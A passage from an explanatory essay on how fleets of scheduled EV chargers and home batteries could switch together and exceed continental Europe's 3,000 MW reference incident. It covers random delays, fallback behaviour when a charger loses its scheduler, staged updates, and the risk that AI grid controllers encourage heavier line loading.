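The EU's 2017 guideline on operating electricity transmission systems sets the *reference incident* for continental Europe at 3,000 MW in either direction. This is the sudden imbalance that the grid's fastest reserves must be able to cover, responding fully within 30 seconds. Switching on all the chargers at once would exceed 3,000 MW by about 17%, as would switching them all off while they were charging.

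Exceeding this figure doesn't make a blackout certain. In January 2021, continental Europe's grid split in two, leaving the northwestern part short of roughly 6,000 MW. The frequency there fell from 50 to about 49.74 hertz and then recovered, partly because operators had contracts that let them cut off large industrial customers. But the reserves must also cover any other failure at the same time, and a fleet that switched by mistake would already have used them all. A region that had just separated from the rest of the grid would also have less reserve than the whole grid.

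Not every charger has a car waiting to charge, so the number of installed chargers needed to move 3,000 MW depends on how many switch at once:

| Share of chargers that switch together | Installed chargers needed to move 3,000 MW |
|---|---|
| 100% | 429,000 |
| 50% | 857,000 |
| 20% | 2.1 million |
| 5% | 8.6 million |

Without scheduling, drivers come home at different times and charge on different days, so only a small share of cars charge at once. Scheduling software can raise that share. If the price drops at midnight, the software can start every waiting car then. The same effect would take even fewer home batteries, because they can supply power as well as draw it. A battery that switches from charging at 5 kW to supplying 5 kW changes the balance between supply and demand by 10 kW, so 300,000 of them could change it by 3,000 MW.

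A company could easily miss the problem in its own safety analysis. Suppose ten companies each manage 50,000 chargers. Each could correctly show that its entire fleet moves only 350 MW, which the grid can absorb. But if all ten follow the same midnight price, the total is again 3,500 MW, even if no company's software malfunctions or connects to another's.

### What a random delay can do

Great Britain's smart charge point regulations of 2021 are a partial remedy. By default, home chargers must wait a random time of up to ten minutes before a scheduled change, although the owner can override the delay. If half a million chargers spread their starts evenly over those ten minutes, demand rises by about 5.8 MW a second, or only 175 MW in the 30 seconds allowed for Europe's fastest reserves to respond fully.

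Demand still rises by the full 3,500 MW within ten minutes, but operators can cover much of a slower rise with other reserves. If they expect it, they can also schedule generation in advance. This is good evidence that a cheap measure can contain the sudden change, as long as each charger generates its own delay. If one central program chose all the delays, a fault in it could give every charger the same one.

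Random delays don't prevent overloads on a local transformer. Suppose a transformer serves 100 homes and has 300 kW to spare in the evening, enough for 42 chargers at 7 kW each. If 60 cars plug in and each charges for about three hours, a ten-minute delay hardly reduces the overlap, and the cars need 420 kW. If each car needs 20 kWh, the transformer can still supply the total of 1,200 kWh in four hours, provided the software takes account of the local limit.

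Designers must also decide what a charger does when it loses contact with the scheduler. Starting at full power protects a driver who needs the car in the morning, but a cloud outage in the evening would then start every waiting car charging at once. Stopping protects the local transformer, but an outage at 2 a.m. could remove thousands of megawatts of demand. Neither option is safe for a whole fleet. Keeping the last schedule until morning would be better, as long as each charger stores it locally and the chargers do not all return to their default settings in the same minute.

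The same arithmetic applies as for the voltage controllers if the software reacts to the grid. Every charger may stop when prices rise, then start again when prices fall in response. A scheduler can avoid this by switching a small part of the fleet at a time. The chargers also need to wait after a blackout before resuming. If 100,000 cars all resumed charging when the power returned, they would add 700 MW to a grid that operators were still restoring.

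A company could therefore defend the claim that its fleet won't disturb the national grid by showing that each device has an independent delay, keeps a local schedule and resumes gradually. The grid operator would also need to add up the companies' fleets, because no company can do that alone.

### The case for containment

Engineers who build these systems could reasonably object that someone with seven questions can find a path to disaster in almost any system. Most recorded cascades stopped after a step or two, and ordinary measures, such as Amazon's division of its cloud into regions, contained many of the failures described earlier.

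Releasing updates in stages is among the cheapest of these measures. If the company first sends new software to 1% of 500,000 chargers and waits a day before continuing, a fault that appears within that day can switch at most 5,000 chargers, or 35 MW. This is a hundredth of the largest step possible without staging. However, a mistake in how the software handles the change to winter time would pass every stage in July and affect the whole fleet on the same night in October. Testing with future dates would catch that mistake, but not every fault with a delayed trigger.

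Local backup also works, and a company can confirm this directly by disconnecting the controller in a test. A company that repeats the test in summer and winter, and for longer than the outages it expects, has a much better case than one that has only tested the AI.

AI may also stop failures that people would miss. US energy officials say it is helping them find weaknesses in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another (Federal News Network, *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations*, 2026). That could make several of the seven questions easier to answer. A fast controller could also act within the 90 seconds that the final cascade in Spain took, when people had little chance to stop it. The experimental evidence for such controllers comes mostly from small simulated grids, but their speed is an advantage, and refusing to use them also carries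 risk.

How much AI controllers reduce the risk also depends on what the utility does with the extra safety. In the earlier example of three lines that can each carry 100 units, suppose one line fails twice a year. If the city draws 210 units, each failure causes a blackout unless the utility immediately cuts 10 units of demand. An AI controller that does this correctly 99 times in 100 reduces blackouts from two a year to one in 50 years.

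Now suppose the city draws only 200 units, so it can lose any one line without harm. The utility installs the same controller and, trusting it, lets demand grow to 210. The loss of a single line, which caused no blackouts before, now causes one every 50 years. The extra power may be worth this to the city, but the controller has made the city's worst case worse. A utility that claims its controller prevents cascades should therefore state how heavily it will load its lines once the controller is running.
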